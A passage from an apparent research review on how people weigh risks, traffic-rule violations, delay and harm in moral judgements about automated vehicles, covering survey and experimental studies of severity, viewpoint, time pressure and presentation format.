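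Neither traffic study varied the stakes within a story. Both research teams recommend comparing low and high stakes in future work, and other research shows that this is feasible. *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement* uses a story about a friend, Pat, who phones after drinking. In three versions, the participant stays in bed and tells Pat to drive home carefully. Depending on the version, Pat is then arrested, crashes alone and spends the night in hospital, or is in a crash that seriously injures other people. In a fourth version, the participant picks Pat up, so Pat gets home safely. The first three versions provide a cleaner comparison of severity because the fourth also changes what the participant does.

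Li, Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Which Matters More*, varied severity in a similar way and tested how it affected the weight people gave to intentions. In one story, a man takes colleagues to a sushi restaurant, either believing that the tuna is fresh or knowing that it is not. The colleagues get either diarrhoea or a life-threatening infection. The experiment had 930 participants, about half of whom judged the man as outside observers. Among these observers, intention predicted blame less strongly when the outcome was severe. The standardised coefficient for intention, which measures how strongly blame rises with perceived intention, was 0.61 for diarrhoea and 0.35 for the infection. In the second story, about a neighbour spraying insecticide, it fell from 0.46 to 0.31 as severity rose. The coefficient for the outcome did not change significantly.

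This is better evidence of a real interaction than the comparison between syphilis and a hijacking, because the act and the two possible intentions stay the same. It is also consistent with the smaller effect of the agent in the hijacking. But blame was higher overall when the outcome was severe, and the scale ended at 7, so people may have had little room to blame the man more for knowing about the risk. A measure without an upper limit, such as how much compensation he should pay, would help to distinguish a real interaction from an effect of the scale's limit. Participants who imagined themselves as the victim showed no significant shift.

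Judgements of blame also differ from judgements of acceptability. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes an experiment in which Jenny's partner in a sculpture class may get burned when she welds a piece of metal. What Jenny believed and wanted affected both how wrong people thought her act was and how much they blamed her. Whether the partner got burned affected blame but had almost no effect on judgements of wrongness. The weight of an outcome therefore depends partly on whether a researcher asks about wrongness or blame.

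In a traffic version, researchers could vary only whether a collision would dent a bumper, break a cyclist's leg or kill the cyclist, and test whether the effect of running the yellow light changes relative to that of the parent's character. The story should state the danger before the parent decides, and some versions should leave out the outcome, because an automated car has to choose before the outcome is known. Pflanzer and colleagues point out that their participants judged actual outcomes, and so may have considered an unlucky driver more reckless than a lucky one who took the same risk.

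## Small risks, broken traffic rules and environmental costs in everyday driving

An automated car has to act before anyone knows the outcome, and in ordinary traffic the outcome is nearly always harmless. Its choices distribute risk among road users. In his dissertation *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel (2024) gives the example of a bicycle lane with no barrier between it and the cars. A car that keeps further from the lane is less likely to hit a cyclist but more likely to hit oncoming traffic. The way a car brakes also divides risk between the vehicles in front and behind.

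### How small risks add up

Suppose that passing a cyclist closely carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing the cyclist. No single pass looks critical, and a human driver could pass this way for a lifetime without hitting anyone. But a fleet of cars running the same software might do it ten million times:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 expected deaths

If the passes are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. Whoever sets the passing distance is therefore making a decision that will almost certainly lead to deaths, although nobody can predict who will die.

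This is why severity and probability need separate measurements. Repeated small risks also change what a study of weights has to find out. In the earlier invented example, a death counted 100 penalty points and crossing the solid line counted 5, so the car crossed the line only if the risk of death exceeded 5 per cent. At one in a million, the risk adds 0.0001 points and the car stays in its lane. Over ten million passes, the car avoids ten million violations, but about ten people die.

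Anyone who would cross the line to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death must count a death at least a million times as heavily as crossing the line. An experiment in which somebody is certain to die cannot measure this ratio. A person who counts a death twice as heavily as a violation and a person who counts it a million times as heavily will both break the law to save a life, and will disagree only when the risk is small.

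According to Krügel, Google and later Waymo described in a series of patents how a car can score each manoeuvre by multiplying the severity of every possible harm by its probability. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in an article also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that even a utilitarian need not accept this method. They compare a one-in-two risk that one person dies with a one-in-three risk that two people die. The first has fewer expected deaths (0.5 versus 0.67), but the second has a higher chance that nobody dies.

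The method used to evaluate risk can change which path a car takes. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares several possible paths for a car near a pedestrian whose movements are uncertain. Some risk measures are based only on the worst possible outcome, while others exclude outcomes rarer than a chosen cut-off. The ranking of the paths depended on the measure and on how much risk counted as acceptable. The ranking of two of the paths depended on how far the car could acceptably break the lane-keeping rule. No path was best under every combination of these choices.

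### Trolley problems with uncertain outcomes

*Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) tested a long-held suspicion among critics of trolley problems that people judge risks quite differently from certain deaths. Its three studies involved 1,011 US residents, each of whom judged one dilemma. In the standard version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person, and 92 per cent of those who saw this version thought the one person should be sacrificed. The figure was 91 per cent when the five had a 1 per cent chance of getting out of the way, even though leaving the trolley on course would then have made a fatal accident slightly less likely.

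In the second study, the five people had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of escape. Support for diverting the trolley fell gradually as the chance of escape rose, reaching 49 per cent when that chance was 80 per cent. Both options then lead to one expected death, because each of the five has a 20 per cent risk of dying, so we would expect people who minimise expected deaths to split evenly.

The gradual fall is harder to explain with that rule. When the five have a 50 per cent chance of escape, leaving the trolley on course leads to 2.5 expected deaths and diverting it leads to 1, so people who minimise expected deaths should divert it just as readily as before. Some participants may have given the odds more weight than they have in a calculation of expected deaths, or answered less consistently as the case became harder. Because each person judged only one dilemma, the results could also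 come from a mix of people, some considering only the number of victims and others only the odds.

In the third study, an empty self-driving car approaches a narrowing lane with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The risk of an accident with the single worker was always 1 per cent, while the risk for the group was 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 per cent. Each risk was a hundredth of the corresponding risk in the trolley cases, but the answers were virtually identical, according to Krügel. When both sides faced the same risk, 90 per cent of participants wanted the single worker to bear it, and this share again declined gradually as the group's risk fell.

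This is good evidence that a large change in the stakes can leave a moral trade-off almost unchanged. The comparison is between separate studies, and the scenario changed from a trolley to a car as the probabilities fell, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out, though that seems unlikely. A more important limit is that participants traded lives against lives, so the result doesn't show that the weight people give to legality or property would be equally stable. A 1 per cent risk is also still ten thousand times the risk in the cyclist example.

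### Setting a safe distance

Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked people to choose a position on the road instead of a victim. Participants saw a self-driving car between two other vehicles and could move it sideways in 99 steps. They read that a collision was very unlikely, that moving closer to a vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. Red bars showed how the probabilities changed. The overall probability of a collision was lowest in the middle and rose exponentially towards either side.

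The researchers varied the number of people in the other cars from one to five. In some versions they replaced the car on the right with a cyclist or asked participants to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car. The survey ran in Germany in December 2021, and each of its 1,807 participants judged one of 29 situations. The sample was representative by age, gender and federal state. It was probably less representative in other respects, because two comprehension questions had reduced it from 4,104 people to 1,807, as Krügel and Uhl's 2022 preprint of *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* reports.

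When each of the other cars carried one person, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers differed, they put it closer, on average, to the car with fewer people. If the self-driving car was empty, they put it 2.17 steps farther from the fuller car for each additional passenger in that car, so five passengers instead of one moved it by about 9 steps out of 99.

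Participants moved the empty self-driving car less when the fuller car was on the right than when it was on the left. In three of the situations with the fuller car on the right, the empty car's average position did not differ significantly from the middle. The preprint suggests that German participants may have been thinking of the emergency lane that drivers must leave free between the far left lane and the others.

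So participants did not simply minimise the probability of a collision. Whether they minimised expected deaths is another matter, because Krügel and Uhl compared their answers with the middle position and not with the position that would minimise deaths. That position depends on how steeply the risk rises. Suppose that the two cars carry n and m people, at distances d₁ and d₂, and that the risk of hitting either one falls in proportion to e^(−kd) as the distance d grows. Expected deaths are lowest where:

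d₁ − d₂ = ln(n/m) / k

With five people on one side and one on the other, a shift of 9 steps makes the two distances differ by 18 steps, which is ideal if each step towards a car raises the risk of hitting it by about 9 per cent. If each step raises the risk by 20 per cent, the ideal shift is only about 4 steps, and participants moved the car too far. They saw the risk as bars without numbers, so it is impossible to tell whether they moved the car the ideal distance or too far. They may have estimated expected deaths quite well, or just felt that the car should keep a bit further from a full car, without working out how much further.

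The versions with the participant on board offer another check, because a collision would kill the participant too. Five against one becomes six against two, so people who minimise expected deaths should move the car only about two-thirds as far. The effect of each additional passenger did fall, from 2.17 steps to 1.62, but the difference is well within the margin of error and equally compatible with no change. Krügel and Uhl also compared situations with equal numbers of victims and found no significant difference. But the number of passengers had no significant effect within either of those smaller groups, so the comparison was unlikely to detect a difference.

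Cyclists received slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.088). Their greater vulnerability could not explain it, since every collision was fatal to everyone. Krügel and Uhl note that one could justify such a bonus morally because cyclists endanger others less. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025), a larger study of almost 11,000 people in eight countries, casts doubt on this bonus. It found no country in which cyclists received a bonus beyond what their vulnerability would justify. In every country, the vast majority of participants weighed the probability of an accident against its severity instead of minimising the probability.

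The German experiment varied severity only by changing the number of people who would die, and the overall probability was always "very small". It had no version in which a collision would only bruise someone, so it cannot show whether people would divide the risk of an injury as they divide the risk of a death. *How does the method change what we measure?*, a comparison of virtual reality with text surveys, had already noted that traffic dilemma studies had not systematically examined expected collision severity, including the speed at impact.

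### Speeding and mounting the pavement

Giving someone more room sometimes means breaking a traffic rule. Krügel mentions a Waymo taxi in San Francisco that drove on the wrong side of the road for almost half a minute to get past people on unicycles and scooters. That is the most severe kind of violation on the scale in the choice study by Gros and colleagues.

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, argue that automated cars should be able to break a traffic rule when obeying it is more dangerous. Traffic law already relies on drivers' discretion, with phrases such as "due care", and police overlook many small breaches or never see them. An automated car constantly records its speed and position, so every breach is documented, and somebody has to decide in advance which ones are acceptable. Reed and colleagues doubt that a longer list of rules would help, because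 no list can anticipate every situation. They want the car to estimate the risks of obeying and of breaking a rule, and to choose the safer course using an ethical goal function approved by legislators.

To find out what others thought, they examined responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales. The 178 respondents included manufacturers, software developers, police forces, charities, law firms and private individuals. The responses are better evidence of the arguments people make than of how widely each opinion is held, because the respondents chose to take part and many had an interest in the outcome.

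Some respondents would never allow a car to speed. They argued that limits reflect the physics of a crash, that any tolerance would become the new limit, and that a manoeuvre that requires speeding should not have begun. Others accepted short breaches, for instance to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrives, or to slow down smoothly where the limit drops. One proposal capped such breaches at 5 or 10 seconds. None of these respondents supported going much faster than the limit, or speeding just because a passenger asked.

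The responses on mounting the pavement are more informative, because the Law Commission asked about the same breach for three purposes. A majority of respondents accepted it as a last resort to avoid a collision, a small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. A minority rejected it for any purpose because of the danger to people on the pavement, especially children, older people and people with disabilities.

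Acceptance fell as the purpose became less urgent. This may be a range effect, since the breach prevents less harm in each successive case, but it is equally consistent with people giving the law more weight when less is at stake. To detect a change in weight, the Law Commission would have had to ask what else respondents would accept in each case to keep the car off the pavement, such as a minute's delay or a dented door.

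Many of the objections to breaking the law were also objections to danger. Respondents who opposed speeding mostly said that speed kills, but a car that assesses danger correctly already takes that risk into account. Reed and colleagues point to a less obvious danger in breaking the law, since other people rely on cars to behave predictably. They cite a 2021 study by Noah Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind, probably in part because of where and when they stopped at intersections. A driver who expects a car to stop at a red light may be in danger if it doesn't, even when there is a good reason for running the light.

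An experiment by Krügel, Uhl and Bryn Balcombe comes closer to separating respect for rules from fear of injury. They gave 1,138 people in the United States a choice between two risky manoeuvres, each of which might cause a fatal accident. In some versions, if one of the manoeuvres led to a crash, the car would stop, call the police and record what had happened, in line with the international convention on road traffic. This conduct could not save the victim, but Krügel reports that it substantially affected which manoeuvre people chose and how moral they thought it was. People evidently care whether a car follows the rules even when this prevents no injury, although a record of the crash also helps to establish who was responsible.

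Support for breaking a traffic rule may fall once the result turns out to be bad. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* describes a study by Meder and colleagues of what a car should do when the outcome is uncertain. About 40 per cent of participants preferred swerving if the car had swerved without hitting anyone, compared with fewer than 20 per cent if it had swerved and hit someone. Their opinion of staying in the lane did not depend on the outcome. Swerving isn't necessarily illegal, but a car that mounts the pavement also visibly departs from what people expect, so doing this would probably attract similar blame if it went wrong.

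### Time, energy, animals, property and distress

Almost everyone agrees that safety matters more than speed. Reed and colleagues report that everyone who answered an online poll at a 2021 European conference on automated driving agreed that a car's AI should optimise primarily for safety, ahead of comfort or travel time. Participants in the rating study by Gros and colleagues also put safety before arrival time. But this ranking doesn't determine how much delay to accept for a small reduction in risk, such as how long a car should wait behind a cyclist.

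Suppose a car with one occupant can wait ten seconds instead of passing closely. Over ten million encounters, waiting takes just over three years of people's time. If a close pass carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, those three years save ten lives, and few people would object. If the risk is one in ten billion, the same three years prevent a thousandth of a death, or more than 3,000 years of waiting for each life saved. Strict priority for safety requires the car to wait in both cases. Anyone who would let it pass in the second case has to decide how much waiting a given reduction in risk is worth, which a poll about priorities cannot determine.

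Expert rankings have the same limitation. In *Ethical and legal challenges of automated driving*, Diaz-Piedra, Liedo and colleagues (2023) used workshops, interviews and focus groups to study how experts and other stakeholders prioritise different values. They did this because daily trade-offs are more likely than extreme situations. Such studies can identify what people want a car to consider, but to program the car, an engineer also needs to know how many seconds, or how much energy, people would give up for a given reduction in risk.

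*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that UN and EU rules for approving automated vehicles treat risk mostly as the risk of people being killed or physically injured. These rules therefore offer little help with other harms.

Time and safety don't always conflict. Some respondents to the Law Commission wanted automated cars to keep up with surrounding traffic, even slightly above the limit, because a slow car frustrates other drivers and may provoke them into dangerous overtaking. Delay also affects people outside the car. Krügel mentions another Waymo taxi that stopped in the middle of a major San Francisco intersection and caused a traffic jam during the morning rush hour. A goal function that includes only the car's own arrival time would leave out almost all of that delay.

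A car uses energy on every trip but rarely injures anyone. A bit more braking and accelerating uses little extra energy on one trip, but the energy adds up across a fleet, just as the risk of death does. The choice study by Gros and colleagues does not measure how people weigh such small amounts. Its environmental levels describe the damage from a single event, up to large-scale destruction, and its coefficients, which were also imprecise, cannot be scaled down to a few extra watt-hours. The study also combined nature, animals and property in one category, so it cannot show whether people care more about a dog than about a light pole.

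Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, although Krügel notes that this preference was not very strong in a group of mostly Central and South American countries. Those were choices between certain deaths. On a real road, the choice is more likely to be whether to brake hard for a dog when another car is close behind. The dog will probably die if the car doesn't brake, while the people behind face a small risk of whiplash if it does. Someone who would always save a person before a dog might still accept that risk.

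None of this work varied the stakes while keeping the trade-off the same, so it doesn't show whether ten seconds of delay, or a dead animal, counts for less when a person might die than when a person might be bruised. Researchers could test this by checking whether the delay people would accept to avoid a repair bill changes when the risk is a death instead of a bruise.

Distress is probably the most common harm in everyday driving, since a car that passes too closely can frighten a cyclist without touching anyone. In discussing pavements, Reed and colleagues say that even at walking pace and with no risk of a collision, a car should not come so close to a pedestrian or someone outside a café that it seems threatening. In the non-critical tasks of the choice study, momentary fear lowered an option's score by 0.21, compared with 0.60 for a minor infraction such as briefly entering a bus lane.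 Taken literally, these scores would suggest that participants prefer a car frightening someone to it briefly breaking the law, but the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors if the errors are independent. That is too little to justify keeping a car on its side of a solid line when doing so frightens the cyclist beside it.

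## How viewpoint, decision-maker and presentation affect the answers

The cyclist beside the solid line and the passenger inside the car have different things to lose from a close pass, so they may disagree about how much room the car should leave, even when the stakes of the situation are the same. People may also judge a machine differently from a human driver, or respond differently to a written description than to a scene in virtual reality. If a study changes one of these features along with the stakes, researchers cannot tell which change affected the answers.

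### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, tested how people weigh self-interest against the number of lives saved. Their online participants saw sketches of a car that could not stop in time. It would either hit an obstacle and kill everyone inside, or hit and kill the people on the road. The researchers randomly assigned each participant the role of a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer. Two experiments had one passenger and either one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Two others had one pedestrian and the same numbers of passengers. In each pair, one experiment used mostly young adults recruited on campus and online, and the other used members of a German online panel, whose average age was nearly 50. Each experiment had between 312 and 388 participants.

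With one life on each side, most participants wanted the car to sacrifice its passenger. In every role, participants' support for saving the larger group rose with its size. But people in the pedestrian's role remained more willing to sacrifice passengers than people in the passenger's role were, regardless of how many lives were on each side.

As more lives were at stake, this disagreement shrank among some respondents but not others. The table measures the gap between the two roles with Cohen's w, which is 0 when two groups answer alike. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 is medium. When Mayer and colleagues calculate effect sizes, they divide by the total number of answers in an experiment, including those from observers and from cases with other numbers of victims, which makes each gap look smaller than it is. The figures below use their test statistics but divide by only the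 number of answers being compared.

| Sample | Larger group | Gap at one against one | Gap at one against ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Pedestrians | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Panel | Pedestrians | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Students | Passengers | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Panel | Passengers | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The gap fell by half or more among the students but hardly changed in the panel. Someone who values their own life as much as two or three others should still sacrifice it to save ten, so if people had only a moderate preference for themselves, the gap should close as the number of others grows. The panel's answers suggest that some people put their own life first however many others are at risk, which is closer to lexical priority than to a large weight. The panel members were older and had more driving experience than the students, but the experiments can't show whether either difference matters.

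People might also have hidden their selfishness. To check, Mayer and colleagues asked 1,380 panel members to imagine being a lone pedestrian whom the car could spare only by killing its five passengers. When asked directly, 41.0 per cent said that the car should sacrifice the five. Other participants answered in a way that concealed their opinion. They saw that statement next to a second one, "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither. If π is the share of people who would sacrifice the five and p is the share born in those months, the share S who answer "both or neither" is:

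S = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

Birth statistics put p at 0.158 in Germany, so the researchers could solve for π. For example, an S of 57 per cent would mean that about 40 per cent of people would sacrifice the five, although nobody could tell which people. A third group saw the opposite statement about birthdays, which should produce the same π if participants understood the instructions. The two estimates agreed within the margin of error, and the combined estimate was 40.1 per cent, almost the same as with the direct question. Embarrassment therefore doesn't seem to explain why a majority chose to sacrifice themselves, though they all made this choice at a computer.

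Under the German ethics code, people who take no part in creating the risk, such as pedestrians, must not be sacrificed for those who do. Most participants agreed with this rule when the choice was between one life and another, but many abandoned it when the car carried several people.

### How large the effect of viewpoint is

The role a person takes when judging a dilemma can matter as much as the number of people who die. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports six online studies and a laboratory experiment, using drawings adapted from the Moral Machine. In the laboratory, 128 people in Denmark judged the same 28 dilemmas as observers, as passengers and as pedestrians. Moving from the pedestrian's role to the passenger's multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian by 2.87. This was a larger effect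 than adding a second passenger to the car, which multiplied the odds by 2.24, but a smaller one than having four passengers instead of one, which multiplied them by 4.59.

The same people answered in all three roles, so differences between people cannot explain the shift. But participants may have noticed what the researchers were comparing and answered as they thought a pedestrian or passenger would.

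Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, varied the danger to the passengers as well as the viewpoint. In virtual reality, 184 people watched a car with two occupants approach two pedestrians on the road. The car could swerve into a parked van in one version and off a cliff in the other. Whatever their viewpoint, almost everyone (a predicted 99 per cent) preferred hitting the van to hitting the pedestrians. Only about 53 per cent preferred going off the cliff, and participants who watched from inside the car were much less willing to choose this than those who watched as pedestrians or observers.

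Viewpoint made a difference only when the car's occupants faced likely death. This is some of the most direct evidence that the stakes change how much self-interest affects a moral judgement, because the road and the people stayed the same. But with 99 per cent agreement about the van, answers could hardly have differed between roles. A van at a higher speed, with perhaps a one-in-three risk of serious injury, would have been a better comparison for the cliff.

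These experiments give little reason to treat observers' answers as neutral, as researchers often do. In the online studies by Frank and colleagues, observers' answers were close to those of passengers and differed from those of pedestrians. Most of these participants lived in the United States and drove regularly, so they may have pictured themselves in the car without being told to. In the cliff scenario, observers sided with the pedestrians. In the panel that Mayer and colleagues questioned, observers agreed with passengers whenever the car carried two or more people. Observers were also unsure of their answers. When Kallioinen and colleagues asked whether a car should endanger a smaller group with children or a larger group of adults, observers who chose to endanger the adults rated their confidence at about 36 out of 100, compared with between 56 and 59 for pedestrians who made the same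 choice.

In the printed examples from the rating study by Gros and colleagues, the car is empty, so participants could not answer as passengers protecting themselves. If a researcher compared those ratings with ratings of ordinary trips in an occupied car, part of any change might come from participants taking a passenger's viewpoint rather than from the difference in stakes.

### Time to think

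Gros and colleagues suggested that people might focus on direct harm in critical scenarios because these seem urgent. The online studies by Frank and colleagues show that urgency can affect answers, at least when the person answering is in a hurry. Participants had 5 or 30 seconds to decide whether a car should kill a pedestrian or its passengers. The table shows how many sacrificed the pedestrian in one study with one passenger in the car and in another with two.

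| Role | One passenger, 5 seconds | One passenger, 30 seconds | Two passengers, 5 seconds | Two passengers, 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% | 60.0% |
| Passenger | 22.0% | 41.3% | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| Observer | 22.4% | 29.1% | 26.4% | 42.2% |

Averaged over the three roles, 20 per cent of people who had 5 seconds to decide sacrificed the pedestrian in both studies, so the second passenger made no difference to them. Among people who had 30 seconds, the share rose from 32 per cent with one passenger to 51 per cent with two. Taken at face value, these results show that the number of lives mattered only to people who had time to consider it. Frank and colleagues interpret this as people following a simple rule against harming pedestrians when they had to answer quickly, and weighing up lives when they had longer.

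The survey software let people answer after the timer had run out, so the researchers removed anyone in the 5-second group who took more than 7 seconds and anyone in the 30-second group who took less than that. In their first study, this removed almost a quarter of the participants. It also undid part of the random assignment, because people who naturally decide quickly remained only in the hurried group. These people may hold different views, which would bias the comparison. For instance, someone with a firm rule against hitting pedestrians needs little time to decide.

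In the laboratory study, the software enforced the time limit and the researchers excluded no one. Time pressure still made people less likely to sacrifice the pedestrian, but the effect was smaller. It multiplied the odds by 0.71, compared with 0.44 in the first online study. Even this estimate is less certain than it looks, because the analysis counts 10,752 decisions without accounting for which of the 128 participants made them. Each participant was either hurried or unhurried throughout, so the effect rests on a comparison of two groups of about 64 people.

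A car does not have this limitation, because it can take the number of passengers into account in a fraction of a second. People also choose its weights long before any crash, so answers given without time pressure are a better guide to choosing them, whichever moral theory those answers resemble. Studies of stakes should therefore allow the same time for critical and non-critical questions, and vary the urgency described in a scenario separately from its severity.

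### Human drivers and machines

If people expected the same of self-driving cars as of human drivers, a car's goal function could copy what they expect of a good driver. Kallioinen and colleagues told half of their participants that a person was driving and the other half that the car was driving itself. What they were told made no significant difference to any of their choices in virtual reality.

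In their second experiment, with 368 people and simpler animations, the car could stay on course and endanger one to four pedestrians, or swerve and endanger one person. When the car drove itself, people found swerving more acceptable from every viewpoint once there were two pedestrians ahead instead of one. When a human was driving, the number needed depended on the viewpoint and on whom swerving would endanger. If it endangered the driver, for example, observers' acceptance did not clearly rise until there were four pedestrians. Kallioinen and colleagues conclude that people have a stronger preference for minimising harm when the car drives itself than when a human drives.

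That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. There was no overall difference between human drivers and self-driving cars, and the pattern depends partly on where a change first becomes statistically significant. For human drivers, the change from one pedestrian to two in the occupant's view narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), which does not show that there was no change.

Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues (2024) examined blame and trust in two online studies. In one, 491 people judged humans and machines in four life-or-death dilemmas. In the other, 490 people judged them in four dilemmas with serious but non-lethal consequences. Participants blamed agents more when lives were at stake, and more for acting than for doing nothing. On average, they blamed humans more than machines but also trusted them more. Trust did not differ between the two kinds of dilemma. Participants'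 agreement with the decision was the best predictor of both blame and trust, whether a human or a machine had made it.

A range effect could explain the higher blame in life-or-death cases, since a wrong decision there does more damage. The stories also changed with the stakes, as in the comparison of a syphilis scare with a hijacking. The difference between blame and trust is still useful to know, because a manufacturer that measured only blame might conclude that the public prefers machines to make these decisions, when measuring trust would lead it to the opposite conclusion.

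### When people think about the programmers

Reminding participants that a machine's priorities come from people can change their answers. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 adults in the United States a version of the trolley problem. A train with no brakes is carrying four miners towards a wall. Diverting it onto a side rail would save the four but kill another miner. Depending on the version, participants judged a repairman, a robot, a robot described as programmed by the company's engineers, or the engineers who programmed it.

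| Who participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question, but mentioning the engineers lowered approval. Some of the individual comparisons are weak. For instance, the 7.8-point drop from what the repairman should do to what the engineers should program has a p-value of 0.058. The evidence is stronger when the versions are combined. If the four groups were about equal in size, the two versions that mention engineers scored about 9 points lower on both questions than the two that don't, a difference of roughly three standard errors.

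Chen and Xie describe the shift as a move towards rule-based judgement. Participants' written explanations partly support this. A language model classified 17 per cent of them as rule-based when participants judged the robot and 27 per cent when they judged the engineers. But some participants may have opposed letting a robot divert the train without believing that it is wrong to sacrifice one life for four. When the scenario mentioned the engineers, about 12 per cent of those judging the robot objected mainly to a machine making such a decision at all, compared with 8 per cent when it did not.

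Chen and Xie's other explanation is that a repairman decides once, under pressure, and may never face such a choice again, while engineers have time to reflect and their program will apply to every later case. People may accept a sacrifice as a tragic exception but not want it as a policy. This matters for moral weights because a goal function is a policy. Asking people what a car should do in one crash may therefore overstate their support for the same behaviour as a rule. Asking how engineers should program the car would be safer.

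All four versions of the story put four lives against one. It is unclear whether people would also become stricter about small matters, such as programming a car to cross a solid line around a cyclist. They might become more lenient, since a sensible policy for routine cases sounds less sinister than a plan for killing someone. If the effect depended on the stakes in this way, a shift in weights would appear in surveys that mention programmers but not in surveys about a lone robot.

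### Text, drawings and virtual reality

The choice study by Gros and colleagues described every outcome in words, while other researchers have put people in virtual cars. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared the two approaches. In its first experiment, 85 people chose which of two people or animals a car should spare. Each participant saw some choices as text and others as realistic road scenes from the driver's seat. About half wore a virtual reality headset, and the rest used an ordinary monitor. In the second experiment, all 93 participants wore headsets, and the researchers cut the time to decide from about 4 seconds to 1.2 seconds for road scenes and 1.6 seconds for text.

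The choices were much the same in every condition. Participants saved children about 90 per cent of the time, elderly people about 10 per cent and women about 60 per cent. People at monitors had unlimited time, so comparing them with people wearing headsets does not fully isolate the effect of the display. But the answers barely changed, which suggests that neither the display nor the time limit mattered much, unless their effects cancelled out.

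Elderly people were an exception, as participants in the second experiment were clearly more willing to spare them in the road scenes than in the text versions. The first experiment's results leaned the same way but were inconclusive. This may be because a text label states a person's age, while a driver has only a second or two to recognise it. If so, the format changed what participants knew rather than their values. Format could also affect what participants know about injuries, since a written task can state that someone will suffer a light fracture, but an animation of an approaching car cannot show this before the impact.

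Time pressure had a weak effect here but a strong effect in the online studies of passengers and pedestrians. Preferences for sparing the young are very strong, so people may be able to apply them even when hurried. The trade-offs that matter for everyday driving, such as damage against a traffic violation, are probably less automatic.

Small details of a drawing can matter more than whether the scenario is shown in a drawing or a headset. When Frank and colleagues moved the lone passenger of a self-driving car from the front seat to the back and changed nothing else, the odds of participants sacrificing the pedestrian instead of the passenger rose by a factor of 2.23. The passenger had no control over the car in either seat, but participants seem to have held someone in the usual driver's seat partly responsible for the car.

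In another of their online studies, a pedestrian who crossed at a red light was less likely to be sacrificed than one who crossed properly (an odds ratio of 0.61). The researchers had expected the opposite, and they realised that participants might have read the red light as a signal for the car. In the laboratory, they drew separate lights, red for the pedestrian and green for the car, and crossing on red then multiplied the odds of being sacrificed by 3.63. The two studies differed in other ways too, but the misread light is the obvious explanation for the reversal.

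Legality is especially open to this kind of mistake, because a picture has to show who is breaking which rule. It is also the attribute with the most disputed evidence on stakes. In Gros and colleagues' ratings, legality and preservation of the car dropped in critical scenarios only about half as much among people who saw 3D animations as among those who saw drawings. The format may be responsible, but the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. Professional ethicists who read or watched the same traffic stories disagreed about whether obeying the rule made the driver's conduct better or worse.

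A researcher could separate the two influences by randomly assigning people to text, drawings or animation and showing each person both levels of stakes. If the exchange rate shifts by the same amount in all three formats, the shift probably reflects the participants' values. If it shifts in only one format, the researcher should first check what people thought they were seeing.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

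A person may answer the same question differently on another day, even if the viewpoint, decision-maker and format stay the same. Some participants in the choice study said they might do this. The low confidence ratings in virtual reality also suggest that many people had no settled view. The average rating was about 50 out of 100 for the choice between children and a larger group of adults.

Repeating a question shows how often people slip and give an answer that doesn't match their usual view. Suppose that one answer in ten is a slip and that slips are independent. Two answers to the same question will then differ in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, of cases. Researchers can reverse this calculation to estimate the slip rate from the share of answers that change. Doing this separately for critical and non-critical questions would show whether people become less consistent as the stakes rise,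 which is one of the effects that can be mistaken for a change in how they weigh the harms.

People can change their answers without making a mistake. Participants in the Danish laboratory study changed theirs in a predictable direction when they moved from one role to another. Someone who imagines being in the car one day and on the pavement the next could sincerely give two answers that no single set of weights fits.

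### Adaptive questions

Slips matter more when a survey adapts to the person taking it. In active learning, software uses earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. This is attractive for estimating moral weights because there are far more combinations of harms than anyone could be asked about.

The simplest version asks about the middle of a range and discards half of the range after each answer. In the earlier example of the car that can either swerve into a bus-only lane or hit a light pole, a participant might accept up to €2,000 of damage to avoid the violation. The software starts with a range from €0 to €3,200, so it first asks about €1,600. Five questions narrow the range to €100, while a fixed list in steps of €100 would need more than thirty.

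Now suppose the participant slips on the first question and rejects €1,600 of damage. The software discards everything above that amount, so later answers cannot correct the slip. It then asks about €800, €1,200, €1,400 and €1,500. The participant correctly accepts them all, and the software concludes that the limit lies between €1,500 and €1,600. If participants slip on one question in ten, the chance of answering all five questions without a slip is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If the slip occurred in a critical scenario and the same person answered the non-critical version correctly, legality would seem to be worth over a fifth less, relative to property, in the critical scenario.

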